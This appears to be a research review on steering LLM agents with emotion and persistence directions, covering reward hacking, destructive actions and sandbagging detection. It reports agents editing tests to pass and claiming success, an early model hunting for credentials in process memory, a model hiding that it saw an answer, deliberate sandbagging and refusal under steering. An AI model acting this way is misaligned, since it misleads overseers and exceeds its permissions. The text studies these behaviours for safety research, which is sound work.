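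The names of these vectors come from the stories that researchers used to build them. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels desperate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional comparison with human emotion is only partly right, because Claude's emotion vectors change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. If so, human psychology is a weak guide to how long a "desperate" agent will keep trying.

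### Should the agent keep trying at all?

Steering Qwen at −0.25 mostly replaced cheating with more honest attempts at a task the agent had already called impossible. For a user, that is better than receiving altered tests and a claim of success, but worse than an early report that the tests contradict each other.

Some of what counts as cheating here may also be fairly harmless. Phan and colleagues point out that ImpossibleBench's inconsistent tests can lead an agent to repair a test openly. Qwen often said that the test contained a typo, which in a sense was true. Its edits still broke an instruction not to modify the tests. But an agent that corrects a faulty test and says so is less worrying than one that hides the change, and a plain cheating rate counts both the same. CheatBench is designed to avoid this problem by making success look possible and making it clear that honest work is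 expected. The nine agents tested on it still cheated often, with overall rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

Repeated failure also explains only part of the cheating on ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues found that the average cheating rate was 33% when agents had one submission and rose to 38% when they had several, with feedback on each. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, possibly because they have to understand the code before they can find a shortcut.

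Simple changes to the instructions can greatly reduce cheating. On shorter coding problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed tests, instead of telling it to pass them all, cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. The same change left o3 cheating on 33% of tasks. On the larger coding tasks, giving o3 the option to hand the problem to a human reduced its cheating from 49% to 12%. Meek and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5-27B's cheating to 2% with a written list of principles against reward hacking. Their best steering vector, which they trained directly to make honest statements more likely and cheating less likely, reduced it to 0%. With that vector, the model solved 82% of the unaltered problems, up from 75%. They expect prompts to work less well in long runs, where instructions can get lost, but they didn't test whether steering works better there.

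More persistence can also lead to rule-breaking. Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview internally most often complained that it kept going when it should have waited for a person. In one session, an early version told the user that it lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code. The user replied that the model had managed to do it before. The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE feature that Anthropic labels "persist after failure" became active after each error.

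It isn't known whether subtracting task badness would make an agent more or less likely to report an impossible task. At −0.25, Qwen still pointed out the contradiction in nearly every reply, so it had the information it needed to report the problem. But if the vector affects the decision to stop honest work in general, subtracting it would delay honest reports as well as cheating.

Meek and colleagues found some evidence that the two decisions overlap. They built one vector from passages where the model cheats and another from passages where it declines to, for example by accepting that the tests will fail. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, and the researchers suspect the shared part reflects pressure to finish the task. For one steering direction, they subtracted the second vector from the first to cancel the shared part and leave what distinguishes cheating from declining. Steering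 against a direction like this might let an agent stop as early as before but end with a report. To test whether task badness does the same, researchers could give the steered agent a way to hand over the task and count how often and how soon the agent uses it.

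## Do emotion and carefulness directions change thoroughness and success?

Emotion and carefulness directions can change how an agent works, but the same emotion can help on one task and hurt on another. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, adding carefulness directions made the agent think more often before acting and take fewer destructive actions. Directions for frustration and paranoia did the same, while directions for peaceful and relaxed states did the opposite. There is weaker evidence that such directions make agents more successful. In the study with the most repetition, the best single directions raised success by about two percentage points, with intervals that included zero.

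### Thinking before a destructive action

A coding agent asked why a database is returning odd results might change the live database while investigating. Anthropic calls this a destructive action, meaning one that is hard or impossible to undo and that the user either ruled out or hadn't properly authorised. Other examples in its system card for Mythos Preview include deleting files the user never mentioned and overwriting another developer's work. In these cases the agent keeps going despite an obstacle when it should stop and consult the user.

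The researchers collected real examples of destructive actions from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, cut each transcript just before the action, and had the model continue from there. The model could take the same action, do something else, or write out some thinking first. Thinking generally made the destructive action less likely, apparently by drawing attention to the risks.

They then steered the model with a large panel of emotion vectors, SAE features and persona vectors. To make a persona vector, Anthropic prompts a model to produce opposite behaviours and takes the difference in activations. Three groups of directions had reliable effects. The system card shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart, but two online summaries, *Section 4b* and besthub.dev's *Inside Claude Mythos*, give similar values read from that chart. The values for thinking come only from the second summary.

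| Directions | Continuations with thinking | Continuations with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | About −2 points | About +4 to +4.5 points |
| Frustration, paranoia | About +3 points | About −5 to −6 points |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | About +3 points | About −5 to −6 points |

Each value is the rate with the direction added minus the rate with it subtracted, so the change from normal behaviour is probably smaller. For example, if the agent took the destructive action in 50% of normal continuations, 52% with a peaceful direction added and 48% with it subtracted, the chart would show +4. Anthropic also chose these groups from a larger panel because they worked, which tends to exaggerate effects.

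Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act now, while negative ones push it to stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad. More frequent thinking may explain only part of the effect. If about 3% more continuations contained thinking, and all of these avoided a destructive action, that would account for 3 of the 5 or 6 points. The rest could come from better thinking, safer choices made without thinking, or errors in reading the chart.

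The same pattern appeared without steering. The researchers compared turns before a destructive action with turns before a harmless continuation in otherwise similar transcripts. Positive emotion readings were higher before the destructive actions, and negative emotion and carefulness readings were lower. *Section 4b* estimates from the chart that the gap in positive emotion grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the last five actions. But the harmless continuations all began with thinking, so the readings may predict whether the model is about to think rather than whether it is about to act destructively.

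These results all come from an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which destructive actions were more common. Anthropic believes such actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, but reports that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

An agent that thinks before deleting a file is being more careful at that moment, but this test didn't measure how much of the task the agent covered or checked, or whether it succeeded. An agent that stopped working would also take no destructive actions.

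Another experiment in the system card steered the model in the session where it had searched for signing credentials. Subtracting an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model drop the search and pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also ended the search, but mostly because the model declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. The search occurred in about 90% of runs without steering and in almost none at high positive doses, where the model refused every time (*Section 4b*). Counting only bad actions would make the two doses look equally good, although the agent kept working only with the negative one.

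In some other settings, moderate positive steering with such a feature made the bad action more common, while stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the action and its wrongness, so moderate steering introduces the idea of the action and strong steering triggers a refusal. Carefulness directions might behave similarly, so researchers need to test them at several strengths.

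Training seems to strengthen the carefulness directions. On the same text, the pretrained and finished models had mostly similar emotion readings, but the finished model had higher carefulness readings. In a separate comparison, the finished model took destructive actions somewhat less often than the pretrained one, but it cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often. A higher carefulness reading may therefore go with fewer destructive actions without preventing cheating.

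### A security agent with 171 emotions

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* mainly examines whether emotion directions improve success. The study comes from Alias Robotics, which makes the tested model and so has a commercial interest in good results. The model, alias3-micro, has 4 billion parameters and specialises in security tasks.

The researchers built the 171 emotion directions much as Anthropic had built Claude's, from 360 short stories per emotion that the model wrote itself. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each emotion's average, and rescaled the result to a length of 1. To steer, they added this direction v to the state h of every token:

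h′ = h + s·‖h‖·v

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of h, and s is the dose. Most tests used s = 0.2 at layer 21 of 32. When v is at right angles to h, this dose turns h by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured doses in the same unit, and their moderate dose was 0.25.

The researchers got the scaling wrong twice. They first based it on the output of a single block instead of the whole residual stream, which made the steering too weak. They then used the average norm over many tokens. A few special tokens have norms 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, so the average was far too high for ordinary tokens and the model crashed.

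The benchmark, Cybench, divides 40 security challenges into 171 subtasks with exact answers. The agent had one attempt at each subtask and at most five steps. The researchers ran the whole benchmark repeatedly with different random seeds, and call each complete run a campaign. Unsteered scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points between campaigns, or about four subtasks, so a single campaign can easily show a gain that is due to chance.

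Calm's early gain of 6.4 points came from a single campaign. The average fell to 2.9 points after three campaigns and 1.4 after five, and ended at 2.1 after ten. These are the results for several directions after ten campaigns each, compared with ten unsteered campaigns:

| Direction added | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | +2.1 | −0.5 to +4.7 |
| Desperate | +2.0 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
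| Serene | +1.6 | −0.5 to +3.7 |
| Patient | +0.4 | −1.5 to +2.4 |
| Docile (placebo) | −0.7 | −2.9 to +1.5 |
| Self-confident | −1.1 | −3.3 to +1.1 |
| Vigilant | −1.2 | −3.6 to +1.1 |

The "desperate" direction has the best evidence of a real gain. Ten fresh campaigns showed a gain of 1.6 points, and all forty campaigns with that direction averaged a gain of 1.9 points, with an interval that just excludes zero. However, the researchers pooled the forty campaigns only after seeing the results.

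Vigilance is the closest of these to carefulness. The researchers expected it to make the agent explore more and perhaps cover more of the task, but if anything it lowered the score. They also measured how often the agent repeated a failed command word for word. The rate was 11.7% without steering and between 11.5% and 15.0% with it, so steering didn't make the agent less likely to get stuck this way.

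Other changes moved the score much more. Subtracting calm at layer 15 lowered the score by 7.1 points at a dose of −0.2 and by 11.2 points at −0.3. The larger loss was 71% of the unsteered score, since the unsteered agent solved only about 16% of the subtasks. Adding calm at that layer at a dose of +0.4 also lowered the score below the unsteered level. These tests generally used three campaigns per dose, but the losses are far larger than the noise. A strong push in many other directions might do similar damage, so these results don't show that the agent needs to be calm.

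Steering can also change which problems the agent solves, and an average can hide this. With the grief-stricken direction subtracted, the agent solved 4.8 fewer subtasks on challenges it could often solve without steering, and 1.2 more on the hardest ones. It made progress on one challenge that it never solved any part of in ten campaigns without steering, or when steered with the calm or desperate directions. That could be useful to someone who can run many attempts and check the answers.

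### Choosing an emotion at each request

The largest gain came from switching between directions. Before each request to the model, a built-in classifier predicted the type of challenge from the last 2,000 characters of the conversation. A router applied the desperate direction for cryptography, the serene direction for reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and the calm direction for everything else. Over ten campaigns, this added 4.2 points, with an interval of 2.2 to 6.1. No other gain measured over ten campaigns had an interval that excluded zero.

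The researchers didn't test choosing randomly among the three directions at each request, so the gain might come from mixing them rather than from choosing well. The closest test rotated blindly through the directions between attempts. Three campaigns, one with each direction, together solved 10.8 points more than a single unsteered campaign, while three campaigns that all used the desperate direction solved 12.5 points more. Variety between attempts therefore didn't help, but switching within an attempt could work differently.

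We can roughly estimate what a random mix would achieve by assuming that each direction keeps its own average gain. The router chose calm for 46% of requests, desperate for 33% and serene for 21%. It applied calm at layer 15, where calm alone had gained 2.3 points. A random mix in the same proportions would gain:

0.46 × 2.3 + 0.33 × 2.0 + 0.21 × 1.6 ≈ 2.1 points

By this estimate, good choices would account for about half of the router's gain. But the router beat calm alone by only 1.9 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

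The full record covers 49 conditions, and the researchers didn't adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. If steering did nothing, about one of them would still show a gain with an interval above zero. However, the router's gain is about 4.5 standard errors, large enough to remain significant after a correction for 49 comparisons.

Differences in the setup are harder to rule out. The router campaigns ran on a different machine from the unsteered campaigns they were compared with. They completed 38 or 39 challenges each, while only 38 worked on the original machine, so some router campaigns had one extra challenge to score on. The archive also lists eight router campaigns on the original machine that aren't among the ten reported. They may have been left out because an early version of the router lost about a quarter of its requests to connection errors.

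There is also little evidence that different emotions suit different types of challenge. The researchers compared 14 steering conditions across seven categories, and none of the 98 effects survived a correction for multiple comparisons. Picking the best condition for each category with hindsight gave a gain of 4.0 points, but when they picked using nine campaigns and scored the choice on the tenth, the gain fell to 0.8 points. A router that chose conditions by category and sometimes misjudged the category would be unlikely to match that 4.0-point gain. A simpler router that chose once per challenge gained 1.6 points, less than using calm throughout.

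The router may also have changed effort. Its responses took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds without steering and 5.9 seconds with calm steering alone on the same machine. If the agent spent the extra time writing more text, it was doing more work per step, which could have raised the score. Differences in server load could also explain the delay.

Emotion directions can also guide an agent without steering. In *EMOTION2SKILL*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) read 27 emotion directions before each decision and added a short description of the readings to the agent's prompt, to help it choose from a library of written procedures. When a procedure had a low success rate, they used sudden shifts in the readings to find steps where it might be going wrong, then had the model use that information to rewrite it. With Qwen3-8B, this method's success rate on ALFWorld's household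 tasks was 5.7 points higher than that of the best competing method, which reached 47.4%.

### Planning and replanning

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at the separate stages of an agent's work. Its method, E-STEER, replaces named emotions with three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (subdued to excited) and dominance (how much in control one feels). The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same tasks with different emotional labels, found the SAE features at layer 17 that changed most, and steered with them at settings from −10 to +10. E-STEER multiplies the setting by another constant before it reaches the residual stream, so a setting of 3 isn't comparable with a dose of 0.3 elsewhere.

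The agent had a planner, a decider that judged plans and answers, and an executor that carried out the steps. It worked on questions that required searching, reasoning or tools. The best settings raised its overall success as follows:

| Scale | Best setting | Change in success from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | +16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | +16.7% |
| Dominance | +3 | +28.0% |

These appear to be relative changes. If the neutral agent succeeded on 25% of tasks, a 28% gain would bring it to 32%. They also come from the best of several settings on each scale, so chance probably inflates them.

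Slightly negative valence (−3) also helped with planning, raising the share of plans that the agent could carry out by 33.2%. At +6, the agent revised its plans 23.2% less often than at neutral, which fits the Mythos Preview finding that positive emotions reduce deliberation. But more replanning isn't always better, since positive dominance settings reduced it by 37.6% compared with negative ones and produced 79.8% more workable plans.

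Some of the measures are weak evidence of thoroughness. Sun and colleagues judged a revised plan by how much it raised the executor's confidence, and they called a final choice rational if it had the highest confidence among the candidates. An agent could do well on both measures while being confidently wrong.

Damage from steering probably also explains part of the pattern. Across the valence settings, the gap between the best and worst success rates was 145% of the average, and the gap was about the same for dominance. If the average was 20%, the gap would be 29 percentage points, so the worst settings must have left the agent barely able to work. In a control that steered randomly chosen features, the variation was 70.9% smaller, which suggests that the emotion features matter, but the researchers ran this control only on single logic questions, not on the agent.

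### Why does calm help on one task and hurt on another?

The studies seem to contradict each other most clearly on calm, but the agents faced different decisions:

| Model | Decision | Effect of calm states | Effect of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether to cheat when no honest solution can pass | Calm reduced cheating | Desperation increased cheating |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Whether to cheat when no honest fix can pass | Not steered | Subtracting desperation cut cheating from 97% to 64% |
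| Mythos Preview (early version) | Whether to pause before a destructive action | Peaceful and relaxed reduced thinking and increased destructive actions | Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects |
| alias3-micro | How to solve a security subtask within five steps | Calm +2.1 points, serene +1.6 | Desperate +2.0 points |

Excessive doses probably don't explain the conflict, because it also appears in unsteered models. In Qwen, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that readings for calm, peaceful and relaxed fell before the agent cheated, while those for guilt and shame rose. In Mythos Preview, positive emotion readings rose before a destructive action. The two models may differ, but each study found the same pattern in its own model with and without steering.

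A direction's label is also a poor guide to its effect. In alias3-micro, calm and patient point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.86), but calm gained 2.1 points and patient 0.4. Calm and desperate gained almost the same despite a cosine similarity of −0.41. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* calls desperate a sign of "resolve", but the researchers chose that reading after seeing the direction help. Frustration and paranoia reduced destructive actions in Mythos Preview, but desperation might not.

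Calm directions may make an agent more likely to continue what it is doing, and distress directions may make it more likely to change course, which would fit most of the results. Distress could then lead an agent to cheat on an impossible coding task instead of making another honest attempt, and calm could lead it to go through with a destructive action it was about to take instead of stopping to think. Both kinds of direction could help a little on the security subtasks, since some of these probably reward staying with an approach and others reward dropping it. This is a guess, and the repeated commands in alias3-micro don't obviously support it.

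*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers the related explanation that the emotion vectors may be stand-ins for the model's representation of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether someone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so the two overlap. Paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a character trait, both reduced destructive actions, perhaps because both go with situations that call for care. If so, desperation would fall when the agent finds any way forward, honest or not.

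Peiris also points to the run in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented its incorrect proof. This is weak evidence against an emotional explanation, since people also feel satisfied with wrong answers. In the desperation experiment, steering increased cheating while the reasoning in some runs stayed composed, which is nearly the reverse of Peiris's claim that it changed the tone of Claude's output but not its behaviour. The situational account is also hard to refute, because one can usually name a suitable situation after seeing the result.

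Anthropic examined two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model had accidentally seen the answer to its task, and it widened its margin of error so that its own answer wouldn't look suspicious. SAE features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, but the system card gives no emotion readings. Taking those readings would be a useful test, because if they were flat, a monitor that watched only for distress would miss this kind of behaviour.

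Steering one model with one calm direction, at the same doses, on both kinds of task would settle the question of calm more directly. If calm makes an agent continue, it should reduce cheating on impossible tasks and increase destructive actions in the cut transcripts. Researchers would also need to check that the calmer agent still notices its failures, because at strong doses, subtracting desperation made Qwen misread failed tests, just as subtracting task badness had.

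## How can one tell that steering changed effort and not something else?

Researchers can attribute a change in token or turn count to effort or persistence only after ruling out other explanations. For example, a steered agent may run longer because it is stuck in a loop, or stop sooner because it can no longer write a valid tool call. None of the steering studies described so far used every control in this table.

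| Other explanation | How it changes a run | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Broken output | Ends it with a malformed tool call or empty answer, or fills it with nonsense | Count malformed calls, empty answers and time-outs at every dose |
| Looping | Lengthens it with repeats | Count only distinct attempts, and report how many runs hit the limit |
| Blindness to failure | Ends it with a false claim of success | Pair each solvable task with an impossible twin, and check that the agent describes the test results correctly |
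| A general urge to act | Adds tool calls of every kind and removes questions | Compare runs before the first failure, and include tasks where the agent should ask |
| Refusal | Ends it with an objection to the task | Sort runs by how they end |
| Changed ability | Ends it sooner because the agent solves the task, or lengthens it with extra mistakes | Give the steered and unsteered models the same capability tests |
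| Disturbance of any kind | Lengthens or shortens it | Steer with random vectors of matching size |

Capability tests can miss broken output if they score only finished answers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B 541 prompts from an instruction-following test. At doses of −0.10, −0.05, 0 and +0.05 along the task-badness direction, the model failed to finish reasoning within 32,000 tokens on 4%, 9%, 16% and 27% of the prompts, respectively. Its score on the prompts it did answer stayed between 82% and 89%. The positive dose would seem to do little damage if judged by that score alone, and anyone counting reasoning tokens might mistake the unfinished answers for extra effort.

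A general tendency to act is hard to separate from persistence, because both produce more tool calls. All five of Yap's vectors made the agent ask the user less often, whichever trait they were derived from. A persistence vector should change behavior mostly after something has failed. If the steered agent already makes more calls than usual before its first failed test, at least part of the effect is something other than persistence.

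Checking for refusals is important because steering in opposite directions can have the same effect on a behaviour. Both adding and subtracting the "unsafe and risky code" feature stopped Mythos Preview's search for credentials, but only adding it did so by making the model refuse. Anthropic found that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative and agitated, and the closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was slight (a cosine of 0.13), but it fits Anthropic's view that the feature also represents disapproval.

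This result complicates a common test of whether a steering effect is real. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that a direction raise the target behaviour, that a control direction reverse the effect, and that random directions do neither. For persistence, the natural check is whether adding the vector produces more honest attempts and subtracting it produces fewer. But if the check relies on run length, a vector could pass by causing loops when added and curt answers when subtracted. The credential feature would fail it despite having a real effect both when added and when subtracted. The check is still worth running, but researchers also need to read how the runs end.

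### How many random vectors are enough?

Random vectors often have no effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for using analogies raised one of Gemma-2-9B-IT's scores from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. But one of the two random vectors that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tried on GPT-OSS tripled its output length and nearly eliminated cheating.

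Pooling the random runs would have hidden this. Across the two random vectors, cheating occurred in 29 of 296 runs (10%), significantly more than the 4% with task badness subtracted (p = 0.021), which looks like evidence for a specific effect. It's safer to compare the steering vector with the random vector that had the largest effect.

That comparison needs more than a couple of random vectors. Suppose the steering vector is no more special than a random one. With n random vectors, each of the n + 1 vectors is equally likely to have the largest effect, so the steering vector comes first by luck with this probability:

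1 ÷ (n + 1)

A steering vector that is no different from a random one would still have the largest effect by chance 33% of the time when compared with two random vectors, 17% with five and 5% with nineteen. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) used at least five random vectors and required the steering vector's effect to exceed the largest random effect. Five can still be persuasive when the gap is wide, as in one of the paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, where it was 33 percentage points.

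Researchers usually take "the same size" to mean equal length, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a push of a given length may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested Gemma on CheatBench, they matched pushes by this natural variation instead. By that measure, a dose of 0.228 of the norm for the random vector matched 0.06 for the task badness vector, almost four times as much.

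Pinto also used a wordiness direction as a control, scaled to worsen the model's text prediction about as much as the refusal direction did. The wordiness direction did not reproduce the refusal direction's effect. Anthropic built its random controls from contrasting sentences unrelated to the behaviour, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These vectors come from the same procedure as the real one, so they are probably a better guide than pure noise to what an irrelevant contrast would do.

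### Why one dose can mislead

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to being conscientious. They added between 1 and 20 copies of each behaviour's steering vector, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As they added more copies, expression of the behaviour typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate number and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in a prompt instead.

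If honest attempts follow the same curve, a dose that is too weak and one that is too strong could both appear to have no effect. To tell them apart, a study needs to test several doses and measure coherence at each.

The effect of steering can also reverse as the dose increases. Yap's tool-use vector raised the share of runs with no tool calls from 38% to 58% at a dose of 2, then lowered it to 26% at a dose of 3. At a dose of 2, the average number of tool calls per run (not counting questions to the user) had already risen from 0.30 to 1.48, because a few runs made many calls while most made none.

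### Moving a dose from chat to an agent

Single chat answers take less time and compute to test than agent runs, but a dose chosen in chat may have a different effect in an agent. Pinto tested this by giving models identical requests either as plain chat or in the ReAct format, in which an agent alternates written reasoning with tool calls. The steering directions made models refuse requests more or less often. Because they didn't target effort, Pinto's numbers don't apply to persistence, but the same method can be used to test it.

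Pinto measured the effect at a range of doses to draw a dose-response curve. A typical curve stays near zero at low doses, climbs steeply and then levels off. Its midpoint, which pharmacologists call the EC50, is the dose that produces half the full effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint was 4.841 in chat and 5.854 in the agent, so the agent needed about 21% more steering.

A simpler comparison is to divide the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat at a single dose. For Llama, that ratio was 0.067 at one dose, which suggests that steering hardly works in an agent, and 1.108 at another, which suggests that it works slightly better there than in chat.

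Invented curves with Llama's two midpoints show how this can happen. Suppose the share of answers that steering changes is:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3 × (dose − midpoint)))

| Dose | Chat | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 62% | 7% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 97% | 61% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

At a dose of 4, the chat curve has begun to climb and the agent curve hasn't. At 8, both have levelled off, so the ratio no longer shows a difference. Because these curves have the same shape, their ratio can't exceed 1. Llama's ratio is 1.108, so its real curves must also differ in shape or height, unless that figure is partly noise.

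Llama's shift is uncertain. When Pinto left out the doses above a preset ceiling, the estimate was 1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59. Llama was also the only model whose midpoint seemed to rise. The clear shifts in other models were downward, so those agents needed less steering than the chat versions.

Stating the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's norm doesn't solve the problem. In the five cases Pinto checked, the norm was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent, so a fixed dose was relatively stronger there. That should lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's rose. Dividing by the norm did make models easier to compare, reducing the ratio of the highest midpoint to the lowest from 479 to about 22.

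Incoherent output can also produce a false shift. In Pinto's fitted curves for OLMo-2-7B, the midpoint was 20.4 units higher in the agent than in chat, but the measured effect crossed the halfway level at a dose 3.6 units lower in the agent. The tests included doses too high for the model to write coherently. At the highest dose, none of the 200 chat answers made sense and only two of the agent's did. Pinto excluded the result, although it was the largest upward shift in the study.

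Pinto advises measuring the whole curve in the agent as well as in chat. This would matter at least as much for persistence, because a long record of failed attempts differs from a chat prompt even more than Pinto's short agent tasks did.

### When a model corrects itself under steering

Steering can also make a model start again, which is easy to mistake for persistence. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday things while steering them with an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability and began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on.

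Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of their steered answers. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers.

In these answers the model is repairing a problem that the steering caused, but by most of the usual measures it would appear to be trying harder, because the answers are longer, contain backtracking and include a second attempt. Successful restarts were most common at intermediate doses, which were strong enough to push the model off topic but too weak to break its writing. Researchers are likely to choose doses in that range. Comparing the results with those from random vectors would help here too, because some random vectors should cause similar restarts.

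When prompted to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of its answers, up from 7.4% without that instruction. An agent's harness may contain similar advice, so the steered and unsteered runs need identical instructions. A model may resist a persistence vector less than it resisted the features steered in that experiment, because the vector has more to do with the task.

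### Building a cleaner direction

A more specific direction leaves fewer side effects to rule out. Ye and colleagues got their best directions from activations just before a behaviour, and they ended some prompts partway through an answer. To make a model mention dogs, for example, they gave it an instruction, a few examples and an answer that broke off at "I feel less stressed with my", then took the activation at the last word.

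That last activation also reflects the question and the half-written sentence. Ye and colleagues remove their influence with "tail subtraction", which subtracts the activation for the same ending without the instruction and examples. For persistence, researchers could take a run that ends with a failed test, record the last activation with and without an earlier instruction to keep trying, and subtract the second from the first. Both versions would contain the same failure, so the difference shouldn't simply represent failing, though it might still represent obedience to instructions.

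It's unclear whether one can predict how well a vector will steer before testing it. Bas and Novak found no link between how far apart the two sets of examples were and how well the vector steered (r = −0.045). Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors were more reliable when the two sets separated well along the steering direction. The results may differ because Bas and Novak measured the distance between the sets' averages, while good separation also requires little spread within each set.

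### A worked experiment on persistence

Suppose a coding agent gives up early in 55% of its runs on hard but solvable tasks, and researchers want to know whether steering along a persistence direction can reduce this to 40%. All results in this example are invented.

They choose 85 bug-fixing tasks that the agent rarely solves in its first few attempts. They make an impossible version of each by changing a test to contradict the specification, as ImpossibleBench does. The agent can hand the task to a person at any point. It can also submit up to 30 times, so the limit rarely cuts off a persistent run.

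The main outcome is based on the number of honest attempts, which are submissions that try a new fix and break no rules. A run counts as early quitting if the agent stops, hands over the task or cheats before solving it or making a fifth honest attempt. The people who label the attempts don't know which runs were steered.

A more capable agent would also quit less often, because it would solve more tasks before it had a chance to quit. The researchers therefore also measure the retry rate, which is the share of failed attempts after which the agent makes another honest attempt. Solving more tasks doesn't by itself raise this rate.

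The researchers build the direction from a separate set of tasks and test a range of positive and negative doses on a third set, running the model as an agent rather than in chat. They discard any dose that increases malformed calls or time-outs, lowers capability scores or makes the agent misreport test results. From the remaining doses, they choose one positive dose for the main comparison before running it. They also keep a dose half as large and the equivalent negative dose, to see how the effect varies with dose.

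The number of runs needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With 50 runs per condition, as in Yap's study, that chance would be only about one in three. Treating all three doses as main comparisons, with a correction for multiple tests, would raise the requirement to about 227 runs per condition.

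Running each of the 85 tasks twice gives 170 runs. Running one task 170 times would also satisfy the formula, but would show only what happens on that task. Braun points out that a vector with a positive average effect often has no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, so the researchers also report how many tasks moved in each direction.

The nineteen random control vectors, tested at the main dose, need 3,230 runs on the solvable tasks. The unsteered agent and the three real doses together need 680 runs on those tasks and another 680 on the impossible twins.

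Suppose the main dose reduces early quitting to 40%, and none of the random vectors reduces it below 46%. (Chance alone would probably bring the lowest of them to about 48%.) The retry rate rises, but the agent makes no more calls than usual before its first failure. It still reports the contradiction in the impossible twins as often as before. This would be good evidence that the direction made the agent more persistent without making it keep trying when a task is impossible.

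Other results would suggest that steering changed something other than effort. If the agent reported the contradiction in 30% of runs instead of 60%, and used the extra turns to try more fixes that couldn't work, the direction would be making it continue whether or not that made sense. If early quitting fell but the retry rate stayed the same, the agent would probably be solving more tasks before it reached the point of giving up, which would mean that steering had changed its ability.

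## Could effort-related directions reveal sandbagging?

Effort-related directions might reveal sandbagging, but as of December 2026 no published study seems to have used an effort or persistence direction to detect it. Researchers have tried deception probes, sparse autoencoder features and other measurements of model internals, which detected some models deliberately built to sandbag and missed others.

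The hypothesis is that a model withholding work has an internal state that a model at its limit doesn't have. Two runs can fail the same task and look alike from the outside, even though one model could have solved it and the other couldn't. An effort direction can tell them apart reliably only if its reading differs between such runs by more than it varies among honest ones. If withholding runs averaged 2 and runs at the limit averaged 5, but honest runs ranged from 1 to 9, the reading would be nearly useless for judging a single run.

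When a model can either solve a task or hold back, its activations must differ between the two cases, because the weights are the same. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured one such difference in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They gave four open models 400 general-knowledge questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked attention heads whose outputs varied together across the questions, kept the strongest 25% of links, and sorted the heads into groups.

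Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own group in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. The share of possible links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points. But these results compare each model only with itself. A weaker model might also have few links within groups, and an auditor who suspects sandbagging has no honest runs to compare against.

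### Why an effort direction might miss it

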